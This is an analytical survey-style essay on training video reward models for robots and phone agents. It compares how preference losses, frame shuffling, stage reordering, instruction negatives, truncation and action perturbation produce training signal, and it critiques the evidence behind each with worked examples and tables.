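### What an ordering leaves open

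Video-Language Critic's scores can take any value, so Alakuijala and colleagues normalize them before training a policy. Comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward, and they sometimes leave other properties undetermined too.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward function and returns what the learner observes, such as the ordering of all possible executions. If two reward functions R₁ and R₂ give the same ordering, then f(R₁) = f(R₂), and the learner cannot tell them apart with any amount of preference data.

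Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Let g(R) be the result we want to compute from a reward function R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions with f(R₁) = f(R₂) also have g(R₁) = g(R₂). An ordering of recorded executions is enough for selecting among them, because every reward function that fits the ordering ranks the same execution highest.

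Ranking outcomes correctly can fall short when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a cautious policy always places the cup but leaves the drawer slightly open, while a fast policy succeeds half the time and drops the cup the other half. Two reward functions can rank these three outcomes in the same order but favor different policies. If a drop earns 0.1, the open drawer 0.2 and a success 0.9, the fast policy averages 0.5 and beats the cautious policy's 0.2. If the open drawer earns 0.8 instead, the cautious policy wins.

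Ranking complete executions also puts few constraints on the scores of single frames. If an execution's reward is the sum of its frame scores, the cup recording's total of 5.5 could build up gradually or come entirely from the last frame. The ranking would be the same, but a policy would get far less guidance if the whole reward came in the last frame.

In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues say that preferences determine a reward only up to changes that preserve order, but that such a reward is enough for effective policy optimization. That may often be true in practice, but the cup example shows that the ordering doesn't guarantee it. Their own model doesn't rely on preferences alone.

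### Robometer: progress and preference together

Robometer trains on progress targets where they are available and on comparisons where they aren't. It is built on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. During training, the model takes an instruction and two videos as input. Liang and colleagues insert a learned marker after each frame of the first video and another at the end of the input. Small networks called heads turn the model's internal state at these markers into three outputs.

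The progress head scores each frame of the first video. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and outputs a probability for each. The target t/T is also represented as a distribution, split between the two nearest bins, so a target midway between two bin centres gives each a probability of one half. The loss is cross-entropy, which is smallest when the predicted distribution matches the target. At inference, the score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

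The bins let the model represent uncertainty that a single number can't. If a prefix has targets of 0.5 and 0 equally often, the best prediction puts half the probability near 0.5 and half near 0. The final score is still the mean of this distribution, 0.25, so the labels still need to be consistent.

The success head gives each frame a probability that the task is complete. Liang and colleagues label every frame after a set point as complete, typically 80–95% of the way through the video, because recordings can continue after the task is done. They leave out the frames just before completion, where the correct label is unclear.

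Robometer's preference head outputs p, the probability that the first video is better. Its loss is −log p if the first video is better and −log(1−p) if the second is. Bradley–Terry has the same loss but calculates p from a separate score for each video. The preference head instead uses both videos at once, so it can compare their details directly. However, its outputs may not fit any single ranking. For example, it could rate A above B, B above C, and C above A.

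The total loss adds the three parts with equal weight. Doubling the weight of either the progress or the preference part worsened results on simulated tasks the model had not trained on.

The training pairs come in three kinds:

- Two attempts at the same task differ in quality, such as a demonstration and a failed rollout. The failure usually has no progress targets, so the model learns only that it is worse.
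- The videos show different tasks, and the instruction fits one of them. That one is better, and the other has a progress target of zero throughout. Half of these pairs come from a single data source, so the model can't rely on the look of the room.
- A stretch of a demonstration is paired with a rewound copy, which either turns back partway or runs backward from the start. The copy is worse, and its progress targets fall as the video reverses.

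Every clip has eight frames. Without this rule, a rewound copy could be longer than its original, and the preference head could choose the preferred clip by length alone.

The training collection, RBM-1M, has about 1.06 million videos from 21 types of robot and from people. About 140,000 come from sources that mix successes with failures, and nearly three-quarters of those were made in simulators. Some sources supply only preference pairs. One of them is the Galaxea collection of 108,000 robot recordings, whose videos end at such inconsistent points that t/T would be unreliable. Training a model purely on progress would require leaving these recordings out or having someone mark where each task ends.

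### What each part of Robometer contributes

Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer with parts removed and tested how well the final scores ranked attempts at the same task. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. They also measured the average gap between the final scores of successes and failures. One test used LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks, and the other used real robots in scenes that were new to the model.

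| Version | LIBERO-90: τ | LIBERO-90: gap | Real robots: τ | Real robots: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress loss, no preference loss | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Both losses, no failed attempts in training | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full model | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full model without rewinding | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Full model without different-task pairs | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
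| Full model without different-quality pairs | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The second row is the best evidence for preference losses on synthetic negatives. That version was trained without failed attempts, so its pairs came from rewinding and from other tasks. On real robots, τ rose from 0.31 to 0.54, which means the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from about 66% to 77% if there were no ties. Adding failed attempts raised the share to 82%. Correlation with frame order on successful videos would not have shown these gains, because it stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 on the real robots.

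Removing rewinding hurt Robometer more than removing either of the other kinds of pair, including the pairs with failed attempts. But two parts of Robometer's loss use a rewound clip, one with falling progress targets and the other as the worse video in a pair. The experiment removed both uses together, so it can't show which matters more. The results also have no error bars, so small differences, such as 0.56 against 0.59, may be noise.

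It is less obvious why the preference loss improves these scores. Robometer's progress head produces the score for a single video, and no formula ties that score to the preference head's answers. But the two heads share an underlying network, and Liang and colleagues suggest that learning to compare videos gives this network a better-organized representation of how well a task is going.

Replacing the joint preference head with a Bradley–Terry loss lowered τ on the real robots from 0.64 to 0.33, about the same as with no preference loss. The paper argues that scoring the videos separately makes poor use of the pretrained model's ability to relate one video to the other.

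How well these losses work also depends heavily on the network. Liang and colleagues enlarged ReWiND's transformer to 500 million parameters and trained it with both the progress and preference losses, on data that included failures. Its τ was −0.14 on LIBERO-90 and 0.01 on the real robots, no better than guessing.

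## What does reordering a demonstration teach?

Researchers reorder robot videos for two purposes. Some shuffle the frames and have a model estimate how far the task has progressed in each one. Others use the reordered video as a synthetic negative, treating it as if a robot had acted in that order.

These purposes require different scores. Frame 8 of the cup recording shows the cup in the drawer and the drawer starting to close. In the puzzle, the right answer for this frame is 80%, wherever it appears in the shuffled list. In a synthetic negative that puts frame 8 right after frame 3, the frame's target is zero because the order is wrong.

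### Shuffled frames as a puzzle

Ma and colleagues call their shuffled-frame method Generative Value Learning (GVL). It involves no training. A vision-language model is shown the first frame, then the rest in random order, and estimates how complete the task is in each. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, states that the order is random and that the robot may make mistakes. If the cup frames are shown in the order 1, 6, 9, 3, 8, the ideal answers after the first frame are 60, 90, 30 and 80 percent.

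The first frame stays in place because many robot videos also make sense backward. Without a known starting point, the frames of a drawer opening could just as well come from a drawer closing.

Presenting the frames together also helps. On the RT-1 demonstrations, the correlation with frame order fell from 0.74 to −0.08 when the model scored one frame at a time. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, including one shuffled demonstration with the correct percentages in the prompt as a worked example raised the median correlation from 0.12 to 0.37.

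A clumsy execution often repeats similar frames, which makes its order hard to recover. Ma and colleagues therefore classify any episode with a correlation below 0.5 as a failure. On their simulated tasks, this rule was right 71% of the time. But it assumes that a successful execution has one recognizable order, which they warn may not be true of wiping and stirring.

GVL shuffles frames because the 2024 model it used gave rising percentages to almost any video shown in order. Not all newer models do this. *ARS* (2026), which proposes a reward system built from AI agents, tests GVL-style prompts on Qwen3.6-27B. With the frames in order, the model's percentage stayed the same over 95% of the ten-step stretches. Shuffling reduced this to 71%. Policies were then trained to copy only the stretches where the percentage rose. The policy based on ordered frames never succeeded, and the one based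 on shuffled frames succeeded 34% of the time. A policy trained to copy every stretch, without any reward model, succeeded 44% of the time.

The survey by Liang and colleagues suggests the opposite. They asked Gemini 3.8 Flash whether progress was rising or falling from one second to the next, and weighted rises and falls equally in the score. The model scored 0.53 with GVL's shuffled prompt, 0.56 with the frames in order, and 0.62 when it compared two neighbouring frames at a time. The prompts also differed in wording, so order may not explain the gap, but shuffling no longer looks like a dependable improvement.

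### Training a model on the puzzle

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to put shuffled frames from an expert clip back in order. The first frame stays in place, and the model ranks the rest from earliest to latest. Training reinforces answers whose rank correlation with the true order is high. *RoboReason* (2026) uses similar exercises to improve general reasoning about robot scenes.

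Maksyuta and colleagues then use the correlation as the policy's reward. Every 15 steps, they shuffle the policy's last 15 frames, except the oldest, and the trained model ranks them. The reward is high if the ranks match the frames' original order.

Suppose a shorter window starts at frame 3 of the cup recording and has four more frames. If those four look like frames 4, 5, 6 and 7, their ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the reward is 1. If the cup slips back at the end and they look like frames 4, 5, 7 and 6, the ranks are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and the reward is 0.8. If the robot just moves the cup back and forth, the order is mostly guesswork and the reward averages about zero.

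Maksyuta and colleagues tested this reward on three levels of Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game. Success rates were 100%, 72% and 32%, compared with 47%, 0% and 4% when the ranking model had no training on the puzzle. On simulated robot tasks, the reward did better than an earlier ranking method but worse than methods that added a classifier trained to recognize expert behaviour. They think it did worse partly because their model sometimes gives high scores to runs that look plausible but fail.

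This weakness comes from the puzzle itself, because the reward measures whether the frames have a recognizable order, and a failure can have one too. A robot that opens the drawer but then carries the cup to the shelf still produces frames that are easy to sort. A ranking model trained only on simulated robot arms worked about as well on the game Catrap as one trained on Catrap. That makes the model easy to reuse, but it also suggests that part of the reward reflects how orderly the changes look, regardless of the goal.

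A further test used videos made by joining forward and reversed pieces of expert videos, so that the robot kept undoing its progress. With one-second windows, the reward still kept accumulating. It levelled off or fell with windows of three to five seconds, and longer windows gave almost no signal. The fixed first frame may be part of the problem with short windows. A short window inside a reversed stretch starts from a later state and moves smoothly away from it, so the ranks can still match the recorded order.

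### Reordered stages as a negative

Chen and colleagues designed RoboLongR for tasks in which one step depends on another. For example, the final image looks the same whether a robot closes an empty drawer or puts a cup in the drawer and then closes it, so a model that scores only the current image will reward both.

Current reward models do badly on mistakes of this kind. The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a set of real executions with wrong objects, wrong destinations, missing items or skipped prerequisites. On this set, 19 of 26 evaluators were worse at distinguishing rising from falling progress than always predicting "rising" would be.

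To make a stage shuffle, Chen and colleagues choose three consecutive segments of a demonstration and swap the second and third. The movements within each segment still look normal. For the cup recording, the result is open, close, place:

| Position in clip | Source frames | What the clip shows | Targets in the demonstration | Targets in the shuffled clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1–3 | The drawer opens | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
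| 4–6 | 8–10 | The drawer closes | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 7–10 | 4–7 | The cup goes into the drawer | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The table uses t/T targets for simplicity, but the zeros would be the same with the (t/T)² targets of the first training round. With the table's targets, the elapsed-time scorer has a loss of 3.71 on this clip and 0.56 on the rewound clip.

The clip misrepresents the mistake it stands for. Frames 8–10 come from a successful execution, so the cup is already in the drawer as it closes, whereas a real robot that skips the placement closes an empty drawer. This difference is visible if the camera can see into the drawer. Otherwise, the two look much the same, and only the earlier frames show that no cup went in.

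Matching the zero targets after a swap therefore requires memory, and RoboLongR has two kinds. The network has direct access to the last 100 frames, and its recurrent module holds 512 numbers that can keep information from further back. In our task, these numbers would have to record that the cup went into the drawer, because no frame shows the cup after the drawer is shut.

### Where the cuts fall

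In the worked example, the cuts fall between steps. Chen and colleagues place cuts automatically, in two rounds of training, and these cuts often fall within a step.

The first round uses segments of equal length. If we cut the cup recording into five equal pieces and swap the second and third, the frame order becomes 1–2, 5–6, 3–4, 7–10. The cup moves into the drawer before the drawer has finished opening, and the last eight targets are zero. Many of the 88 simulated training tasks are also short, such as pressing a switch or closing a jar, so a swap may only rearrange parts of a single movement.

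For the second round, the first-round model scores each demonstration. Chen and colleagues smooth the score curve and cut where it bends most sharply, assuming that a change in the pace of progress marks a new stage. If no bend is sharp, they go back to five equal pieces. They found usable bends in 91% of the opening and closing recordings, but in only 52% of those that combine several steps, where order matters most.

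The second round raised the success rate of policies trained with the reward from 28.8% to 31.8%, and a third round added only 0.2 points. Cutting demonstrations at predefined stages such as reaching, grasping and placing gave a success rate of 29.8%. This counts slightly against the view that shuffles teach prerequisites, since meaningful stages should make better negatives, though a gap of two points could be chance.

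### Scores on reordered, rewound and spliced videos

The test on 180 held-out demonstrations also included splices. These keep the correct order, so the score should hardly change.

| | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in average score after reordering | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Drop after rewinding | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Drop after splicing | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Correct video scored above its reordered copy | 55% | 90% |

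RoboLongR did not become noticeably worse at predicting progress on unaltered demonstrations, where its mean squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.021 for ReWiND. Some of the test swaps exchanged neighbouring segments, as in training, and others exchanged segments further apart. Chen and colleagues report only the combined result, so it is hard to say how well the model handles swaps it was not trained on.

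The splices control for the effect of the cuts themselves. If RoboLongR simply lowered its score after any cut, splicing would lower the score about as much as reordering does, but it lowers it an eighth as much.

But the control is imperfect, because the joins in a splice are smoother than those in a shuffled clip. Chen and colleagues only use a replacement stage if it involves the same kind of object and the conditions before and after it match. A spliced cup placement still begins with an open drawer and ends with a cup inside. In the shuffled clip, the cup jumps from outside the drawer to inside it between two frames. RoboLongR had also trained on splices. A model that only reacts to large jumps could do well on both tests.

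### Policies trained with the shuffle

Chen and colleagues trained policies on 18 simulated tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. Each policy was first trained to imitate 20 demonstrations, which gave an average success rate of 7.8%. It was then trained for 200,000 steps with the learned score as its reward. Success rose to 31.8% with RoboLongR and 22.6% with ReWiND.

Without the stage shuffle, RoboLongR reached only 24.3%, the largest loss from removing any one component. Without the recurrent module, it reached 28.9%. The shuffle therefore seems to account for most of the advantage over ReWiND, although RoboLongR, unlike ReWiND, also corrects its reward model during practice.

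They also tried to teach order without negative examples, by training the same kind of reward network to predict the current stage and penalizing it when the predicted stage went backward. Policies trained with this reward reached 20.1%. The penalty may not help much here, because a robot that skips a step still appears to move forward through the stages.

The advantage over ReWiND was larger on the nine tasks with strict prerequisites (37.8% against 23.6%) than on the nine with a more flexible order (25.9% against 21.6%). We would expect this if shuffles teach prerequisites, but the two groups also require different movements, which could explain the difference. The ablation averages over all 18 tasks, so it doesn't show whether removing the shuffle reduces performance most on the strict tasks.

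On a real arm, RoboLongR's policies succeeded in 23 of 40 trials (95% confidence interval 42–72%) and ReWiND's in 10 of 40 (14–40%). These intervals are wide but don't overlap, whereas the intervals for single tasks do. For example, RoboLongR's policy put an object in a drawer in 7 of 10 trials (40–89%), and ReWiND's did so in 2 of 10 (6–51%).

### When another order is also right

Suppose a demonstration of setting a table shows the plate first, then the fork, then the knife. Putting the knife down before the fork would be just as good, but a stage shuffle gives that order a target of zero. Tasks with more than one valid order are common. Chen and colleagues say that only three of their 18 evaluation tasks require the main steps to be done in a fixed order.

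The damage depends on the other demonstrations. If they all put the fork first, every knife-first video in training has a target of zero. If instead half of them put the knife first, and half of all demonstrations also have a shuffled copy, the knife-first order appears twice as often in real demonstrations as in shuffled copies. With three equally long stages, the target at the end of the second stage is 0.67 for a real demonstration and 0 for a shuffled copy. A model that can't tell the copies from real videos would learn the weighted mean, 0.44.

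The ranking test may count this error as a success. RoboLongR ranked 162 of the 180 pairs correctly, and 90 of the pairs come from flexible tasks. Even if all 18 mistakes were on those tasks, the model scored the reordered copy lower in at least 72 of the 90. Some of these swaps must have broken a real dependency, such as picking up the knife before putting it down, but others may have produced an acceptable order.

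Any such penalty did not cancel the benefits, since RoboLongR did better than ReWiND on every flexible task. But the policies began by copying demonstrations, so they may rarely have tried a different order.

The concerns about valid orders and cut marks partly exclude each other. Real videos have no cuts, so a model that relies on cuts won't penalize a real robot for putting the knife down first, but it also won't penalize one for closing an empty drawer. A model that has learned the demonstrated order will penalize closing the empty drawer, but it may also penalize putting the knife down first.

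Results on uncut videos suggest that RoboLongR learned more than how to spot cuts. Chen and colleagues scored real failed executions in which the robot had skipped a prerequisite. ReWiND gave substantial rewards to failed and valid executions alike. RoboLongR separated them more clearly, especially for storing an object in a drawer, stacking cups into a basket and building an arch. When the robot failed at wiping a board, RoboLongR's score still rose a little near the end, as the board came to look clean. However, these are a few illustrative cases, and they don't separate the effect of the shuffle from that of the memory.

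### When the robot corrects its mistake

Suppose the robot closes the drawer too early, reopens it, puts the cup in and closes it again. It has completed the task, but the shuffle's labels assign zero to everything after the first mistake. If the reward model applies this rule to real videos, a policy gets no reward for correcting a mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shuffles can penalize both recoveries and valid orders, and leave broader tests of both to future work.

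Human labels can be more precise, but someone has to watch the recordings to make them. For *Grana* (2026), annotators marked where each step of a task ended and where the robot lost progress. In one nine-step assembly, a screw slips during the seventh step. The score falls to 6/9, which keeps the credit for the six finished steps, and rises again as the robot retries.

Another option is to write the order down as a rule. In *Video2STL* (2026), a vision-language model generates the specification, and a program tracks the furthest stage reached in the required order. Each new stage earns an equal share of the reward. In our example, opening the drawer earns a third, but closing it empty and reopening it earn nothing. Placing the cup and closing the drawer then earn a third each, so the recovery gets full credit.

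The rule still has to be correct. One that required the fork before the knife would treat a harmless change in order as a failure, just as the shuffle does. This part of the reward depends on the furthest stage reached, which never goes down, so taking the cup back out doesn't lower it. *Video2STL* adds a second signal based on the last few moments of the execution, and that signal would have to detect that the cup was removed.

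## How can a different instruction or an earlier ending turn a success into a failure?

A successful video becomes a failure when it is paired with an instruction it doesn't fulfil. This pairing, called an instruction negative, leaves every frame unchanged, whereas rewinding and reordering alter the video. ReWiND and Robometer both train on instruction negatives, with a progress target of zero at every frame. How much a model can learn from a pair depends on how close the wrong instruction is to the right one.

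### Three wrong instructions for the cup recording

Suppose a spoon lies on the table beside the cup, and there is no towel in the picture.

| Wrong instruction | Why the recording fails it | What a model has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| "Fold the towel" | There is no towel | Which objects are in view |
| "Open the drawer" | The drawer ends up shut | The state of the drawer at the end |
| "Put the spoon in the drawer" | The spoon never moves | Which object the robot moved |

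A scorer could check whether the objects named in the instruction appear in the video and then count frames. It would score the towel instruction correctly but give the other two a final score of 1.0, because the drawer and the spoon are both in the video.

"Open the drawer" also causes a labelling problem. The robot opens the drawer in frames 1–3, so a target of zero for those frames would be wrong. A single label for the whole episode avoids this if it depends only on the final state. "Close the drawer" is worse because the recording arguably fulfils it, yet a program that picks instructions at random could label that pair a failure.

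The spoon instruction is hard to reject only because the spoon is in view. If the spoon were absent, the model could reject the instruction as easily as the one about the towel.

Some wording changes should not affect the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests whether reward models score paraphrases consistently. The benchmark excludes "amber block" as a paraphrase of "orange block" because "amber" could refer to a different block. It also excludes "drop the apple" as a paraphrase of "place the apple". A hard instruction negative needs changes like these.

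In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) built a training set with hard negatives from 34 simulated tasks. They sorted the tasks into six categories, such as lifting and rotating, and paired demonstrations with other instructions from the same category. For example, a video of a robot lifting a red block might be paired with "lift the blue block". Half the examples kept their original instruction. Because all the instructions come from real tasks in the dataset, the wording alone doesn't reveal which pairs are wrong.

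Their fine-tuned vision-language model classified 91% of the simulated test pairs correctly from one camera, compared with 68% for the best of three off-the-shelf models. On real videos, where they mismatched instructions at random, their best version reached 74% and an off-the-shelf model reached 75%.

Grislain and colleagues also report that the model trained on simulated instruction negatives detected 89% of 400 failures in another simulator, most of them physical mistakes such as a slipped grasp. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the test contained no successes, so a model that labeled everything a failure would have scored 100%.

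### Writing new instructions for a fixed video

For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues have language models write new instructions for each video instead of borrowing them from other tasks. Their reward model gives a whole episode one grade from 1 to 5. They chose this scale after experiments in simulation, where policies learned faster when a trained model scored progress than when one labeled success or failure. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score, and people can assign them more consistently.

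The pipeline has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. GPT-5 mini plans a different way to fall short for each grade from 1 to 4, with each closer to success than the last.
3. Qwen3, a small language model, writes one command for each grade.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and grades. If they are inconsistent, the pipeline generates a new set.

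In one of their examples, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on a stove. "Place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit, because the robot did move the pepper, and "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. For the cup recording, a set of commands might look like this:

| Grade | Meaning | Possible instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change | "Put the spoon in the drawer" |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | "Put the cup on the shelf" |
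| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement is missing | "Put the cup and the spoon in the drawer" |
| 4 | Only a minor requirement is missing | "Put the cup upside down in the drawer" |
| 5 | Complete | "Put the cup in the drawer" |

A scorer that ignores the instruction has to give all five pairs the same grade. The best single grade is 3, which is wrong by 1.2 grades on average.

The planning prompt rules out commands that are already satisfied at the start. This excludes "close the drawer", because the drawer starts closed. The prompt also requires the commands for grades 3 and 4 to name the same target object as the original command, so a command about a different object can only appear at grade 1 or 2.

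Generated instructions, unlike borrowed ones, can differ in style from the original instructions. A full-length demonstration always gets a 5 with its original instruction and a lower grade with a generated one, so a model could grade from the text's style and ignore the video. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by prompting the planner to match the original's style. Their second kind of negative should also help, because it pairs the original instruction with lower grades.

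### Ending the video early

Lee and colleagues make the second kind by clipping each successful video at early, middle and late points while keeping its instruction. If the cup recording stops at frame 3, the drawer is open but the cup is still on the table, which might earn a 2. If it stops at frame 7, the cup is in the drawer but the drawer is still open, which might earn a 4 if the instruction includes closing it.

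GPT-5 mini also checks these grades, which matters when a recording continues after the task is over, because a late clip can still show a success.

Clipping successful demonstrations adds more to a model that grades whole episodes than to one that scores every frame. ReWiND scores every frame and already trains on the prefix ending at frame 5, with a target of 0.5, so a clip ending there would add no new training signal.

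Clips can also end with an object still in the gripper. The new instructions don't cover this case directly because the planning prompt forbids commands about releasing the gripper for grades 2 to 4. Models do misjudge such endings. For example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics, gave a 5 to a rollout that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel it was supposed to be on.

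But the robot in a clip makes no mistakes, and the clip just ends before it finishes the task. At frame 5 the robot has a firm grip on the cup and is moving it into the drawer, and a few more frames would show it arriving. Clipping a successful demonstration can't produce the errors that may cause a real failure, such as closing the gripper on empty air, jamming the cup against the edge of the drawer, or pulling at a stuck handle until time runs out.

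Clipping also does little to stop a model from relying on elapsed time. The elapsed-time scorer gives a clip ending at frame 5 a final score of 0.5, which is about right. The new instructions expose this reliance because videos of the same length get different grades under them.

Clips also don't show progress being lost, since a longer clip of the same demonstration normally earns at least as high a grade. In their survey, Liang and colleagues ran the smaller RoboReward model on successively longer prefixes of real executions. It detected only 4% of the drops in progress, the lowest share of any evaluator they tested. They attribute this to the five-grade scale, which is too coarse to register most changes, but the training data probably contribute too. The final grades were still useful for filtering. The tenth of executions that RoboReward ranked highest contained about twice the share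 of full successes expected from a random selection.

### Who checked the labels

The finished dataset has 54,135 examples, with 45,072 for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. No task description appears in more than one of these sets. Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, with at most 1,200 episodes from each component dataset. The rest come from RoboArena, a collection of real policy rollouts that people had scored from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted those scores to the five grades. RoboArena supplies 7,337 of the training examples and 1,000 of the test examples, including naturally occurring failures.

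For the test set, a person also watched each video and accepted or rejected its grade. The check was not fully independent, because each example had only one annotator, who could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning on the screen.

The instructions for GPT-5 mini's own check also seem to conflict. They list handling the wrong object as an example of grade 1, but also require rejecting any example whose named target doesn't match the object in the video. Read literally, the second rule would exclude "put the spoon in the drawer" for the cup recording. Some of the hardest negatives may therefore be missing from the training set.

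### The benchmark and the ablation

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on the data, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then compared 22 models on the test set, including their own two. The measure is the mean absolute error, or the average distance between the predicted grade and the labelled one. A selection of the results:

| Model | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena only |
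|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, not fine-tuned | 1.032 | 0.929 |

RoboReward 8B came first and RoboReward 4B came fourth. The first column averages 23 data sources with equal weight, so RoboArena makes up only one twenty-third of it despite having 35% of the test examples. The column therefore mostly measures agreement with labels that GPT-5 mini helped to make. This may inflate the score of GPT-5 mini, which beat the larger GPT-5. GPT-5 mini led the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B by 0.2 across all sources but was slightly behind it on RoboArena, where people gave the scores.

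The same doubt applies to RoboReward, which trained on labels from the same pipeline. But RoboReward 8B also had the lowest error on RoboArena, perhaps partly because it had trained on other rollouts from that collection. The newer *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a model about the same size as RoboReward 4B that scores 10 percentage points higher on a different benchmark.

To find out what the negatives contribute, Lee and colleagues retrained the 4B model without some of them:

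| Training data | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clips | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clips and no new instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Across all sources, the new instructions cut the error by 0.375, and the clips cut it by another 0.230. On RoboArena, neither made any real difference. The large gains are on test examples that came from the same pipeline as the training negatives, so they show that the model learned to grade this kind of example, but not that it got better at grading real robot failures.

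The synthetic negatives may still help with real failures. All three versions trained on RoboArena's human-scored rollouts and may already have learned what they needed for that robot from them. This experiment therefore can't show whether synthetic negatives help with real failures on a robot for which no real failures are available.

### Training a real robot with the grades

Lee and colleagues then used RoboReward 8B to train policies on a WidowX robot arm. The policy received a reward only at the end of each episode, and training lasted 6,000 steps per task. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy with a person judging success, and with grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They tested each policy in 20 trials per task:

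| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward closed most of the gap to the human rewards, especially on the drawer. But with 20 trials, the difference between 80% and 90% is only two trials. The experiment also didn't test a reward model trained without synthetic negatives, so it supports the reward model as a whole but doesn't show how much the negatives contributed.

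### Telling one drawer from another

The drawer task doesn't test whether the model reads which object the instruction names. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested this directly, as part of a study of policies trained against learned rewards. They took 3,584 simulated executions in which a robot was supposed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and had Robometer score the same videos again under other instructions. The table gives its average probability of success:

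| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the top drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer does use the instruction, since its scores fell almost to zero when the instruction asked for a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, the robots that had opened the middle one scored higher than before. For the cup recording, this means the model can reject "fold the towel" but may well accept an instruction about the spoon.

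RoboReward 8B did no better, even though its training included instructions written to be nearly right. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average grade of 4.91 to executions that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one. Luo and colleagues conclude that the training data would need to show the same action on a different object. RoboReward's rules about target objects may have excluded many such examples. The test also used simulated images, while RoboReward was trained on real ones, which could partly explain the result.

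Even a perfect set of counterfactual instructions changes only the text paired with each recording. When a robot makes a real mistake, such as putting something in the wrong place, the scene changes while the instruction stays the same, as Liang and colleagues point out in their survey. If every recording of "put the cup in the drawer" shows the cup going into the drawer, the model never sees that instruction with the cup ending up on the shelf.

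### The same idea on a phone

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UI-Genie*, train a reward model for software agents that operate phones by tapping and typing. They also start from recordings of completed tasks, and corrupt them in three ways:

- Early truncation stops the recording at an intermediate step, just as clipping does.
- Cross-task substitution replaces part of the recording with actions from another task in the same app, as if the agent had misunderstood the goal.
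- Redundant continuation adds unnecessary steps after the task is complete, as if the agent hadn't noticed that it was finished.

Substitution probably suits phones better than robots. A phone's screen often changes completely after one tap, so a splice is less noticeable there than in a robot video, where it might make a cup jump across a table. Redundant continuation treats unnecessary steps after completion as a failure, whereas Robometer, which is for robots, labels the frames after completion as successful.

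The reward model achieved an F1 score of 82.1 out of 100 when judging whole recordings, compared with 74.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58.9 for the model it was built from. F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. However, the reported counts imply that about 400 of the 450 failures in this test came from the same corruptions as the training data, and only 50 came from an agent's own attempts. Xiao and colleagues also trained the model on incorrect single actions, and none of their ablations removes the corrupted recordings, so it is unknown how much the corruptions contributed.

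Over three rounds, the reward model picked out an agent's successful attempts, and the agent trained on them. The agent's success rate on 138 phone tasks rose from 18.1% to 38.7%.

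## How are failures made by disturbing the robot's actions?

The remaining way to make failures is to disturb the robot's actions, which is called perturbation. Researchers then have to run the changed actions on a real robot, in a simulator, or in a learned model that generates video.

When the robot's actions are disturbed, the consequences unfold forward in time, which answers the main objection to rewinding. But running the changed actions on a robot or in a simulator requires a scene that can be set up again, which rules out most existing recordings of real robots. Labeling also takes more work, because a disturbed action may not cause a failure if, for example, the cup still lands in the drawer.

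### Ranking rollouts by noise

The idea is older than today's video reward models. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, wanted to train policies that outperform the demonstrations they learn from. Their method, D-REX, doesn't assume that the demonstrations succeed, only that they are better than random behaviour. It has four steps:

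1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Run this policy with different amounts of noise. At each step, it takes a random action with probability ε and its own action otherwise.
3. Rank the rollouts by ε, treating less noise as better.
4. Train a reward model on this ranking with a preference loss, and use the reward to train a new policy.

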